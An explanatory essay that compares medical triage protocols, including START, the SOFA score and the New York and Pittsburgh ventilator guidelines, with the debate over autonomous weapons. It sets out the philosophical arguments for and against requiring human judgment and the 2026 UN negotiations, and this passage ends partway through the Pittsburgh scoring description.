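# What medical triage protocols show about the need for human judgment in autonomous weapons

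## What are triage protocols and autonomous weapons, and why compare them?

Triage is sorting patients by priority for treatment when there is not enough for all. Hospitals, ambulance services and armies use triage protocols, which are written procedures, often based on a score, that set the order in which patients get a scarce treatment such as a ventilator or an intensive care bed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two are worth comparing because both raise the question of how much of the decision about who lives a person must make, rather than a rule or a machine.

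States are now arguing over that question for weapons. On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the elements include a requirement of control and human judgment. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference ended in November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already flown in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Medicine has much longer experience with rules that decide life and death.

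### From the battlefield to the intensive care unit

Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for triage. Health care must be at least modestly scarce. A health worker must assess each patient, usually in a brief examination. That worker must also follow an established plan, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria, which separates triage from ad hoc choice. They point out that somebody must have drawn up the plan and somebody must have chosen it for the occasion. The person who applies it is the triage officer. In protocols for scarce hospital treatment, this is a clinician who is not treating the patients concerned.

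The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally referred to farm produce. Most scholars credit the first formal battlefield system to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon. Before Larrey, according to Dhamrait, Barthel and colleagues' *Historical Impact of Baron Dominique-Jean Larrey* (2026), armies left the wounded where they fell until the battle was over, and surgeons then treated high-ranking men first. From about 1792, Larrey treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", as quoted in Turner and Shah's *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (2024). Even this simple rule limited the surgeon's discretion, because he could no longer treat a lightly wounded officer first on account of his rank.

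Later surgeons changed the rule's aim. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for deferring treatment of the lightly wounded and of those who would probably die even if treated. During the Crimean War the Russian surgeon Nikolai Pirogov sorted casualties into four groups and left the hopeless to priests and nurses, according to *The Life and Work of Nikolai Ivanovich Pirogov (1810-1881)*. The American Civil War began without any such system. Walt Whitman, who dressed wounds for the Union army, described men waiting their turn regardless of their condition. The National Museum of Civil War Medicine, in *The Development of Triage*, finds no evidence that anyone used the word "triage" in that war.

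The word "triage" spread in the First World War, when a hospital of 300 or 400 beds might suddenly receive a thousand cases. A surgical manual of the time told doctors to let an urgent case wait if treating it would take hours they could spend on a dozen others almost as urgent. Its rule was "the greatest good of the greatest number." Iserson and Moskop explain that this meant doctors would let some patients die whom they could have saved.

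Triage did not always aim to save the most lives. Another handbook from the same war put conserving manpower ahead of the interest of the wounded. When the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could soon fight again, ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. A doctor could follow that policy without a mistake and still leave men to die of their infections, because the deaths followed from the policy's goal.

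The first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments dates from 1964. In the 1990s, about twenty senior emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester, who thought triage in their city was chaotic, wrote flowcharts that sort arriving patients into five categories by their symptoms. At least 90% of UK emergency departments later adopted the flowcharts, according to *Manchester Triage System* (2026). Ordinary emergency departments eventually treat everyone, so triage there mostly determines who waits.

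Disaster triage goes further. Under the World Medical Association's categories, which services around the world have adopted in some form, people in immediate danger whom doctors can save get a red tag, those who can wait a while get yellow, and those with minor injuries get green. The black tag, "expectant", means no priority. It goes to people beyond rescue and to complex surgical cases that would force the doctor to choose between them and other patients.

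The best-known protocol for assigning these tags is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Staff of a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983 so that responders with little training could sort each victim in thirty seconds or less. The responder first tells everyone who can walk to go to a separate area, and those people get green tags. If a remaining victim is not breathing, the responder repositions the airway, and a victim who still does not breathe gets a black tag. Any other victim gets a red tag if they take more than thirty breaths a minute, have poor circulation (blood takes over two seconds to return to a pressed fingertip) or cannot follow simple commands. Everyone else gets a yellow tag.

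In *Pre-hospital care delays in trauma-related mass casualty incidents* (2026), an international survey, 46% of about 225 emergency workers reported using START, more than any other system. Respondents listed "reliance on clinical judgment" among the limitations of their various systems, so even in the field a written rule does not remove judgment altogether. START also has a high rate of overtriage, which means it gives red tags to people who do not need them. A review of US disasters cited by Iserson and Moskop found that most casualties never meet a triage officer at the scene, because bystanders find them and drive them to hospital.

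In intensive care, the scarce resource is a bed or a machine that one patient may need for weeks, and triage protocols tend to rely on scores. The most common is the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which measures failure in six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. In the United States, these protocols are usually part of crisis standards of care, the rules that a state or hospital activates when demand for care exceeds supply.

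Other countries had fewer written triage rules. For *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian physicians in Germany. The physicians said that battlefield and mass-casualty triage followed algorithms, while pandemic triage had no algorithm or national standard. The sample is too small to represent German doctors in general, but the interviews suggest that some kinds of triage are more rule-bound than others.

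The distinction between ex ante and ex post triage matters more in intensive care than at a roadside. In ex ante triage, doctors choose between patients before either starts treatment, as when two patients need a hospital's one free ventilator. In ex post triage, doctors withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another, for example by disconnecting someone who has been on the ventilator for five days when a patient with much better chances arrives. The physicians whom Seelig and colleagues interviewed regarded ex post triage as ethically permissible, both in the field and in a pandemic. It is also the form of triage that comes closest to killing, since someone has to switch off a treatment that is keeping a person alive.

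### Who does what in an autonomous weapon

States took years to agree on a definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), a late draft, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applies if a human sets the parameters of the target.

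Before the group adopted its final version in September 2026, in den Bosch explained the wording in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The wording refers to what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. In den Bosch also distinguished between a commander specifying a particular group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have picked out, and specifying a category of targets from which the system picks. A commander who specifies only the category is still using an autonomous weapon.

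People usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon can fire. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part after someone switches the weapon on.

The line between being on the loop and out of the loop is blurry. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence in war, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. Its commander can turn it off, which sounds like being on the loop, but the entry classifies the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and attacks targets. The entry treats the difference between the two arrangements as one of degree. The same goes for Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun for defending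 ships. A sailor may be able to step in but cannot monitor or react nearly as fast as the machine, so the power to stop an attack is of little use.

Human approval can also involve little judgment. US policy since 2012 has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American delegation's explanation to the UN group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" has full control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. The delegation also concluded that people can build judgment into the automation when they design it. Not everyone will accept that, but the remark about the button is right, and it applies to hospitals as well.

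The same three arrangements could apply to a rule about ventilators. In the first, the protocol gives each patient a priority, but no one gets a ventilator until a triage officer approves the assignment. In the second, hospital software calculates the priorities from patients' records and assigns the next ventilator unless a clinician objects within, say, ten minutes. In the third, the software assigns ventilators, and perhaps reassigns them, without any clinician involved.

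A protocol on paper belongs with the first, since it does nothing until a person uses it. But that person may have little to decide. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) stresses that triage officers must assign patients to categories by the established criteria, not at will. An officer who reads off a score and signs the form is in the loop only in the same limited sense as the operator with the button. The people who chose the criteria, perhaps years earlier, set a category without seeing the patients who would fall into it, just as a commander tells a weapon what kind of thing to attack without seeing the particular targets.

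### Two claims and two steps

People who want a human to make the decision to kill may mean either of two things, and many mean both.

The outcome-based claim is that humans must make the decision to kill because machines would make more mistakes, or worse ones. It depends on evidence, so anyone who relies on it alone should stop requiring a human decision if machines turn out to err less than soldiers do.

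The intrinsic claim is that a human must make any decision to kill, even if machines would make fewer mistakes. On this view, a machine's decision to kill is wrong because of how it is made, for instance because nobody weighed the life in question, and it remains wrong however low the machine's error rate is.

Triage is a good test of both because doctors have long practised it and have written much of it down. Moskop and Iserson observe that many triage systems allow one patient to die so that others can have life-saving treatment, and that triage officers categorise patients without asking for their consent. The profession accepts this openly. The World Medical Association calls it unethical to keep a patient "beyond hope" alive at all costs when others need the resources.

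So anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because they think no rule should ever settle a death must also object to the black triage tag, or explain what makes war different. The obvious answer, which may be a good one, is that triage rations rescue while a weapon kills. Triage therefore does not refute the objection, but people who make it must say exactly which feature of the machine's decision they object to.

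Triage offers numerical evidence on the outcome-based claim, which war rarely does. Researchers can compare a score's predictions with which patients lived or died, and they can do this in two ways. Discrimination is how well a score ranks those who will die above those who will live. Researchers often report it as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is whether the death rate a score predicts matches the rate observed, overall and in each group. Suppose a score gives a 30% risk of death to each of 200 patients, 100 in each of two groups. If 15 die in the first group and 45 in the second, the total of 60 matches the prediction, but the score is badly wrong for both groups because it predicted 30 deaths in each.

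None of this applies directly to autonomous weapons, because a doctor applies a triage protocol, while an autonomous weapon acts alone. There are two steps between a surgeon who treats whom he thinks best and a machine that acts without anyone. The first is giving the surgeon a protocol to follow, and the second is removing the person who applies it.

In the first step, the doctor follows a written rule for whom to treat first instead of using her own judgment. She still examines the patient, takes the measurements and ties on the tag. She can also notice that the rule is wrong for a particular patient, refuse to apply it, and answer for that refusal afterwards.

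The second step is from rule to machine. Software takes the measurements, applies the rule and acts on the result, replacing the person on the spot. This step can look small in START because each question has a yes or no answer, so a computer could follow the rule as well as a firefighter. But finding the answers may be harder to automate, because somebody has to tilt back the patient's head and see whether breathing starts.

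A person can accept the first step and refuse the second. They may welcome rules because rules keep a doctor's prejudices out of the choice, and still want a doctor there when the rule takes effect. Evidence for one step may not support the other. If a score predicts deaths better than clinicians do, that supports the first step but is little evidence about what happens when a sensor fails and nobody is present to see it. If a paper protocol does badly, the fault may lie in the score or in the tired person who added it up, and a machine using the same score would have only the first problem.

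Soldiers took the first step long ago. A sentry ordered to shoot anyone who crosses a wire is following a rule written by someone who never saw the people it applies to. Replacing the sentry with a sentry gun that applies the same rule completes the second step. But the human sentry could have seen that the person at the wire was a child and held fire.

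## Why do many people hold that a human must decide to kill?

People who object to autonomous weapons often have in mind someone like that sentry, who can see that the person at the wire is a child. They disagree about why the decision to shoot should be his. Some make the outcome-based claim that a machine would shoot more children than he would. Others make the intrinsic claim that a human should decide even if the machine would shoot fewer.

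Philosophers and lawyers have made four main arguments that a human must make the decision to kill. Two of them, about the victim's dignity and the killer's reasons, support the intrinsic claim. The third, that the law of war requires judgment, mostly supports the outcome-based claim. The fourth, about who can take the blame for a wrongful death, does not fit neatly under either claim.

### A machine cannot respect the person it kills

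In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Machines have neither morality nor mortality, he argued, and so should not have power of life and death over people. His argument has four steps:

- Anyone who decides to kill a person must take the worth of that person's life into account.
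- Only a being that understands what it is to live and die can do this.
- An autonomous weapon does not understand it, and no human is considering the target at the moment the weapon picks one.
- So killing a person with an autonomous weapon violates that person's dignity.

None of these steps concerns accuracy. In a later essay, Heyns wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the decision "even if it may be more accurate than humans", and that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. Applied strictly, this view would require sending soldiers into a battle where they would kill twenty civilians, even if autonomous weapons would kill only five.

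The philosopher Peter Asaro put the argument in legal terms in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that the rights to life and due process imply a duty never to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that particular use legitimate. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, on a meeting with outside experts, holds that it matters how people die, including how the decision to kill them is made, as well as whether they die. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that autonomous weapons reduce a human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations."

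But soldiers seldom meet this standard either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the critics have a romantic and outdated picture of war, in which most killing happens face to face. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it kills and does not weigh their lives one by one. If dignity requires such weighing, artillery violates it too, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

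Defenders of the argument can answer that the crew at least decides to make this attack, at this time and place. In its report, the ICRC asks for something similar, a direct link between what the human intends and what the weapon eventually does. The answer is reasonable, but it gives up part of the argument, because it requires a human to consider each attack rather than each victim. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one field for ten minutes, knowing who is in it, has arguably considered the attack too.

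Leonard Kahn raises a different objection in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect for Human Dignity* (2022). He argues that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always offends dignity. He proposes judging conduct instead: in a just war, an attack respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, does not aim at civilians and keeps accidental harm to them as low as possible. An autonomous weapon would pass this test if it behaved as a responsible soldier would.

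Kahn's test turns the dignity argument into an argument about outcomes, and Heyns's followers will say that it leaves out what they care about. They and Kahn disagree about whether dignity concerns what happens to the victim or how the decision was made, and measuring error rates could not settle that disagreement.

### A machine has no reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser look at the killer rather than the victim. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against that group, for a just cause, and he enlists. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Many people would still think it worse to send him than to send a soldier who fights to protect others, although the same enemies die either way. If they are right, the reasons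 behind a killing matter as well as its results. From there the argument is short:

- Whoever kills in war should do it for the right reasons, such as protecting people from attack.
- An autonomous weapon has no reasons for what it does.
- So something is morally missing when it kills, even if a conscientious soldier would have killed exactly the same people.

The racist is an imperfect stand-in for a machine, because a machine has no reasons, whereas his are bad. A soldier who feels nothing about killing and follows his orders step by step would be a closer match, and sending him seems less obviously wrong.

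Heller argues that an autonomous weapon makes no decision, so the objection that it decides without reasons fails. In his view, the weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and the people who settled what kinds of person and object it would attack have already decided to kill. He says it is the critics who treat the machine as a person. Purves and his co-authors disagree. They argue that such a weapon is meant to choose between targets, so it takes over the soldier's task and is not inert like a bullet.

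Which of them is right may depend on in den Bosch's distinction between specifying a particular group of targets and only a category. A commander who picks out one column of tanks has reasons for attacking those tanks, but one who names only a category, such as any armed man in a district, has reasons for a policy and none that concern the particular men who will die.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also claim less than is needed to justify a ban. They conclude that a machine's choices would be morally deficient in at least one respect, which leaves open whether saving enough lives could make up for it. They go further in arguing that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. If that is true, hospital rules cannot capture moral judgment either, which should concern the people who write them.

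Other critics think that killing is acceptable only if the killer also suffers psychologically for it and risks his own life. Heller replies that these critics overestimate how much soldiers think about the consequences of killing and how ready they are to sacrifice themselves. If killers had to risk their own lives, it would also be wrong for a sailor to kill with a missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away.

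### Nobody can fairly take the blame

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done it, he would have committed a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot, and finds nobody suitable:

- Nobody may use a weapon in war unless someone can fairly take the blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
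- Blaming the designers is unfair if the weapon chooses targets in ways they could not foresee, especially if they warned the army about this.
- Blaming the commander is unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine the weapon's choice.
- Blaming the machine makes no sense, since nobody can punish it.
- So using such a weapon in war is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

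Like the intrinsic claim, the argument would still hold if the aircraft made such a mistake only once in a thousand missions. But it requires only that somebody can answer for each killing, and a different way of assigning responsibility might achieve that without a human deciding on each one.

The step about the commander is the weakest. People routinely blame someone who knowingly imposes a risk on others, such as a driver who sets out with failing brakes. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and launches it near a village anyway, looks much like that driver. Blame seems unfair only when the commander could not have known how the weapon would behave. For this reason, the ICRC makes predictability central in its report, and warns that machine learning could make the choice of targets inherently unpredictable.

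Heller calls the gap "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Human soldiers leave gaps too. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter commits no war crime, and nobody goes to prison for the death. Still, investigators can ask that soldier what he saw and why he fired.

The ICRC's lawyers do not fully share Sparrow's view. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds pointed out that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, but she also insisted that the commander "remains accountable." If she is right, Sparrow's gap closes, at least in law. Whether courts would convict commanders is a separate question.

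### The law of war needs judgment

Two principles of the law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, matter most here. Distinction means that soldiers may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm that the attacker expects it to do to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons reason from these principles as follows:

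- To attack lawfully, the attacker must tell who is a legitimate target and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
- Both tasks depend on people's intentions and on the circumstances, which nobody can write down fully in advance.
- Machines handle such things worse than humans do.
- So autonomous weapons will break the law more often than soldiers.

It can be hard to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier about to surrender. Judging proportionality is even harder, because there is no common unit for comparing a bridge with the lives of three people who live beside it.

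This argument is based on outcomes, so better machines could defeat it. Asaro's version is less vulnerable because he reads the principles of distinction and proportionality as themselves requiring human judgment. On his reading, a machine acting alone would break the law even when it attacked the right target, so his objection is intrinsic, though he makes it in legal terms.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in war, though he does not predict that they will behave perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot can wait until it is clear that someone is hostile, because it need not protect itself, and that it will not avenge a dead friend. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with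 dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting or kicking someone without need.

Heller makes the same case from psychology. He argues that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Decades of research on bias, emotion and the limits of the body show that real people do not behave like this, least of all in combat. He also thinks the law demands much less understanding of context than critics suppose, and he expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with it better than human soldiers ever have.

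Compassion might make the sentry hold fire, but Heller argues that obeying the law does not depend on compassion, that stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion itself sometimes leads soldiers to do harm. His argument is persuasive about armies in general, but a particular sentry might still have spared the child at the wire.

Arkin and Heller are right that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers. But their comparison relies largely on forecasts of how such weapons will perform, and armies rarely publish figures on whom their weapons kill by mistake.

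A machine that makes fewer errors per attack can still cause more errors in total if it lets an army attack more often. If an army makes 100 attacks and errs in 10% of them, it makes ten mistakes. If a machine halves the error rate but lets the army attack 300 times, the army makes fifteen. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted target selection let the United States strike an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, and that civilians died.

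The worry about outcomes that Heller takes most seriously is that weapons sparing soldiers and civilians make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most new weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Requiring a human to approve each shot would not remove this worry, since remote-controlled drones spare the attacker's soldiers just as well.

Campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control", but Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people would certify in advance that a weapon can comply with the law. A hospital does something similar when it approves a triage protocol before a crisis, except that it also keeps a clinician at the bedside.

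### What states have agreed

States debate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva in November 2026, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

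On the first day, Russia held up the conference by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed a five-year period for discussing optional guidelines, NPR reported. Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates finally agreed to have the Group of Governmental Experts "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

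The group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reports that states put off choosing between them until the drafting is over. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a treaty mandate. Both argue that existing law is enough, and Russia has added that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the philanthropic group Lex International lists India among the key opponents of negotiations.

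Most governments that took part disagreed, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Stop Killer Robots campaign gives a similar count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

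In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Despite their different votes, both sides accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The draft under discussion in March 2026, which ThePrint quoted, included "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to ensure that these weapons comply with that law. A government could accept that wording because it agrees with the fourth argument, about legal judgment, and still think that dignity is irrelevant.

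UN and Red Cross officials go much further. Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology", which is the intrinsic claim. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office took the same position in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), saying that some decisions "must forever remain with the human being".

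The UN and the ICRC want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The first ban would answer Sparrow's worry about blame and the worry about lawful judgment, and a state could support it even if it cared only about outcomes. The second is harder to justify without the dignity argument, because it would cover even a weapon that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) welcomed the expert group's elements as a record of what states had converged on, and told the group that a binding treaty would need several more elements.

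### What the public thinks

Public opinion may have a legal role. The Martens Clause, first included in the Hague Convention of 1899, provides that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether this is a binding test for new weapons or an ethical guide. In its report, the ICRC treated opinion polls as one possible sign of the public conscience. It found that polls up to 2018 showed general opposition to autonomous weapons, and more opposition to them than to remote-controlled weapons.

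The survey by Jungherr and colleagues is more recent and more detailed. Ipsos conducted it in January 2026, polling 9,000 people across nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three not. In each set of three, the AI either advised people, acted with a human in the loop or acted by itself.

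Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the six uses in all nine countries. Respondents supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and their support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Otherwise they did not distinguish much between uses, and the researchers describe the public as "conditionally permissive" towards military AI.

Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support for these uses was believing that AI in general brings benefits, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who thought it morally unacceptable for a machine to kill without human control were more opposed to fully autonomous killing, but not broadly more hostile to military AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more. The researchers suggest that these people may think their country cannot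 risk going without it. These findings are correlations, and most respondents have probably never thought about a particular weapon in detail.

Jungherr and colleagues measured only opposition on principle. They cite other research showing that some people object because of the results they expect, and might accept an autonomous weapon that worked well. The low support for autonomous killing therefore does not show how many people hold the intrinsic claim and how many expect the machines to make mistakes.

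## How does a ventilator protocol decide who is treated?

States and hospitals have published their ventilator protocols, so anyone can check how much they leave to the judgment of the person applying them. Two American protocols worth working through are New York State's 2015 guidelines for a severe flu pandemic and the University of Pittsburgh's COVID-19 framework, revised in April 2021.

Neither protocol has the force of law. When sued over its guidelines, New York argued that they were non-binding and that it had never adopted them as official policy, according to a news report reposted by Not Dead Yet, a disability rights group. Hospitals took up the Pittsburgh framework more widely. *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Suresh, 2020), an article for the university's affiliated hospital group, reported that hundreds of hospitals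 had adopted it or were doing so. But both protocols are mainly plans. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reported that no state or hospital had yet officially needed to allocate ventilators by SOFA score, the measure New York relies on.

### The SOFA score

European intensive care specialists drew up SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. They did not design it to predict death, as *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* points out, although patients with high or rising scores do die more often.

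Staff give each organ system 0 to 4 points and add them up. These are the cut-offs, following *The SOFA score*:

| Organ system | What staff measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) divided by the share of oxygen in the air breathed | 400 or more | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, on breathing support | under 100, on breathing support |
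| Circulation | Mean blood pressure (mmHg), or the dose of drugs needed to keep it up (micrograms per kg per minute) | 70 or more | under 70 | dopamine up to 5 | dopamine above 5, or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5.0 or more |
| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12.0 or more |
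| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 150 or more | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of eye, speech and movement responses | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |

The kidney score can also be based on urine output, with 3 points for less than 500 ml a day and 4 for less than 200 ml, but New York's version leaves out this measure.

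The lung measure is the ratio of a patient's arterial oxygen pressure to the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so a healthy person with an arterial oxygen pressure of 95 has a ratio of 95 / 0.21, or about 450, and scores 0. A patient on a pressurised mask who breathes 80% oxygen and has a pressure of only 72 has a ratio of 90 and scores 4.

All six systems count equally, so a patient whose lungs and kidneys have both failed completely gets the same score, 8, as a patient with moderate trouble in four organs.

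### New York's three steps

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) adapt an earlier plan from Ontario. They apply to every adult in a hospital who needs a ventilator, whether or not the patient has the pandemic disease. They cover people who live on a ventilator at home or in a nursing facility only if those people go to a hospital, where they come under the same rules as other patients. The patient's doctor takes the measurements and sends them to a triage officer or committee, which decides whether the patient gets a ventilator.

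**Step 1** excludes patients with conditions that will kill them almost at once even with every treatment. These are certain kinds of cardiac arrest, irreversible low blood pressure that does not respond to treatment, a brain injury so severe that the patient does not move in response to pain, burns that leave at most a 10% chance of survival, and "any other conditions" with the same outlook. The 2007 draft also excluded patients on dialysis and those with advanced cancer and a poor prognosis. The task force dropped dialysis because it does not predict imminent death, and cancer because doctors could interpret "poor prognosis" in too many ways. A request not to be resuscitated does not count against a patient. If staff cannot find out whether a patient has an excluding condition, they may assume that the patient does not.

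The task force rejects old age as a criterion, but age still affects who is treated because the burns chart uses it, though only to predict survival. On the chart, a 25-year-old with burns over 65% of the body has at least an even chance of survival with intensive treatment, while a 72-year-old with the same burns counts as "expectant" and gets no ventilator.

**Step 2** turns the SOFA score into a colour. Red patients get ventilators first, and yellow patients get any that are left. Blue patients get a ventilator only if one is free and nobody else needs it, and green patients do not need one.

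**Step 3** repeats the score after 48 hours on the ventilator, again after 120 hours, and every 48 hours from then on. It looks at the change in the score as well as its level:

| Colour | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | SOFA 7 or less, or only one failing organ | 7 or less and lower than at the start; for patients who started yellow, 11 or less and lower | 7 or less and clearly lower than at 48 hours |
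| Yellow | 8–11 | 7 or less and unchanged | 7 or less, but only a point or two lower |
| Blue | Over 11, or an exclusion criterion | Over 11, an exclusion criterion, or 8–11 and unchanged | Over 11, an exclusion criterion, or 7 or less and unchanged |
| Green | No significant organ failure, or no need for a ventilator | Off the ventilator or coming off it | Off the ventilator or coming off it |

The 120-hour chart has no box for a patient who still scores between 8 and 11. Such a patient presumably counts as blue, since red and yellow both require a score of 7 or less by then.

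If there are more red patients than ventilators, the officer is not allowed to choose by comparing them. The task force regards 5 points and 6 points as practically the same chance of survival, so it calls for a lottery, with a new draw each time a ventilator comes free. It rejected first come, first served because poorer people may reach hospital later. A child goes ahead of an adult with the same prospects, but age does not count between two adults. The NYC Health Department's *COVID-19 Pandemic Patient Surge* departed from this in April 2020, advising the city's hospitals that in extreme scarcity age could break ties within a colour.

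A patient already on a ventilator can lose it only if an eligible patient is waiting. The officer takes it from a blue patient first, or from a yellow patient if there are no blue ones, again choosing by lottery among patients of the same colour. A red patient always keeps the ventilator. Between official assessments, a patient can lose the ventilator only if an exclusion criterion suddenly appears.

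### Pittsburgh's points

Under the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), there are no exclusion criteria. Anyone who would normally qualify for intensive care stays in the queue, and the queue runs on a priority score from 1 to 8, where a lower score is better. The score has four parts:

- **Survival to discharge.** The patient gets 1 point if the risk of dying in hospital is below 25%, 2 points from 25% to 49%, 3 points from 50% to 75% and 4 points above that.
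- **Death within a year.** The patient gets 4 more points if doctors expect an end-stage condition to cause death within a year, even if the patient survives the present illness.
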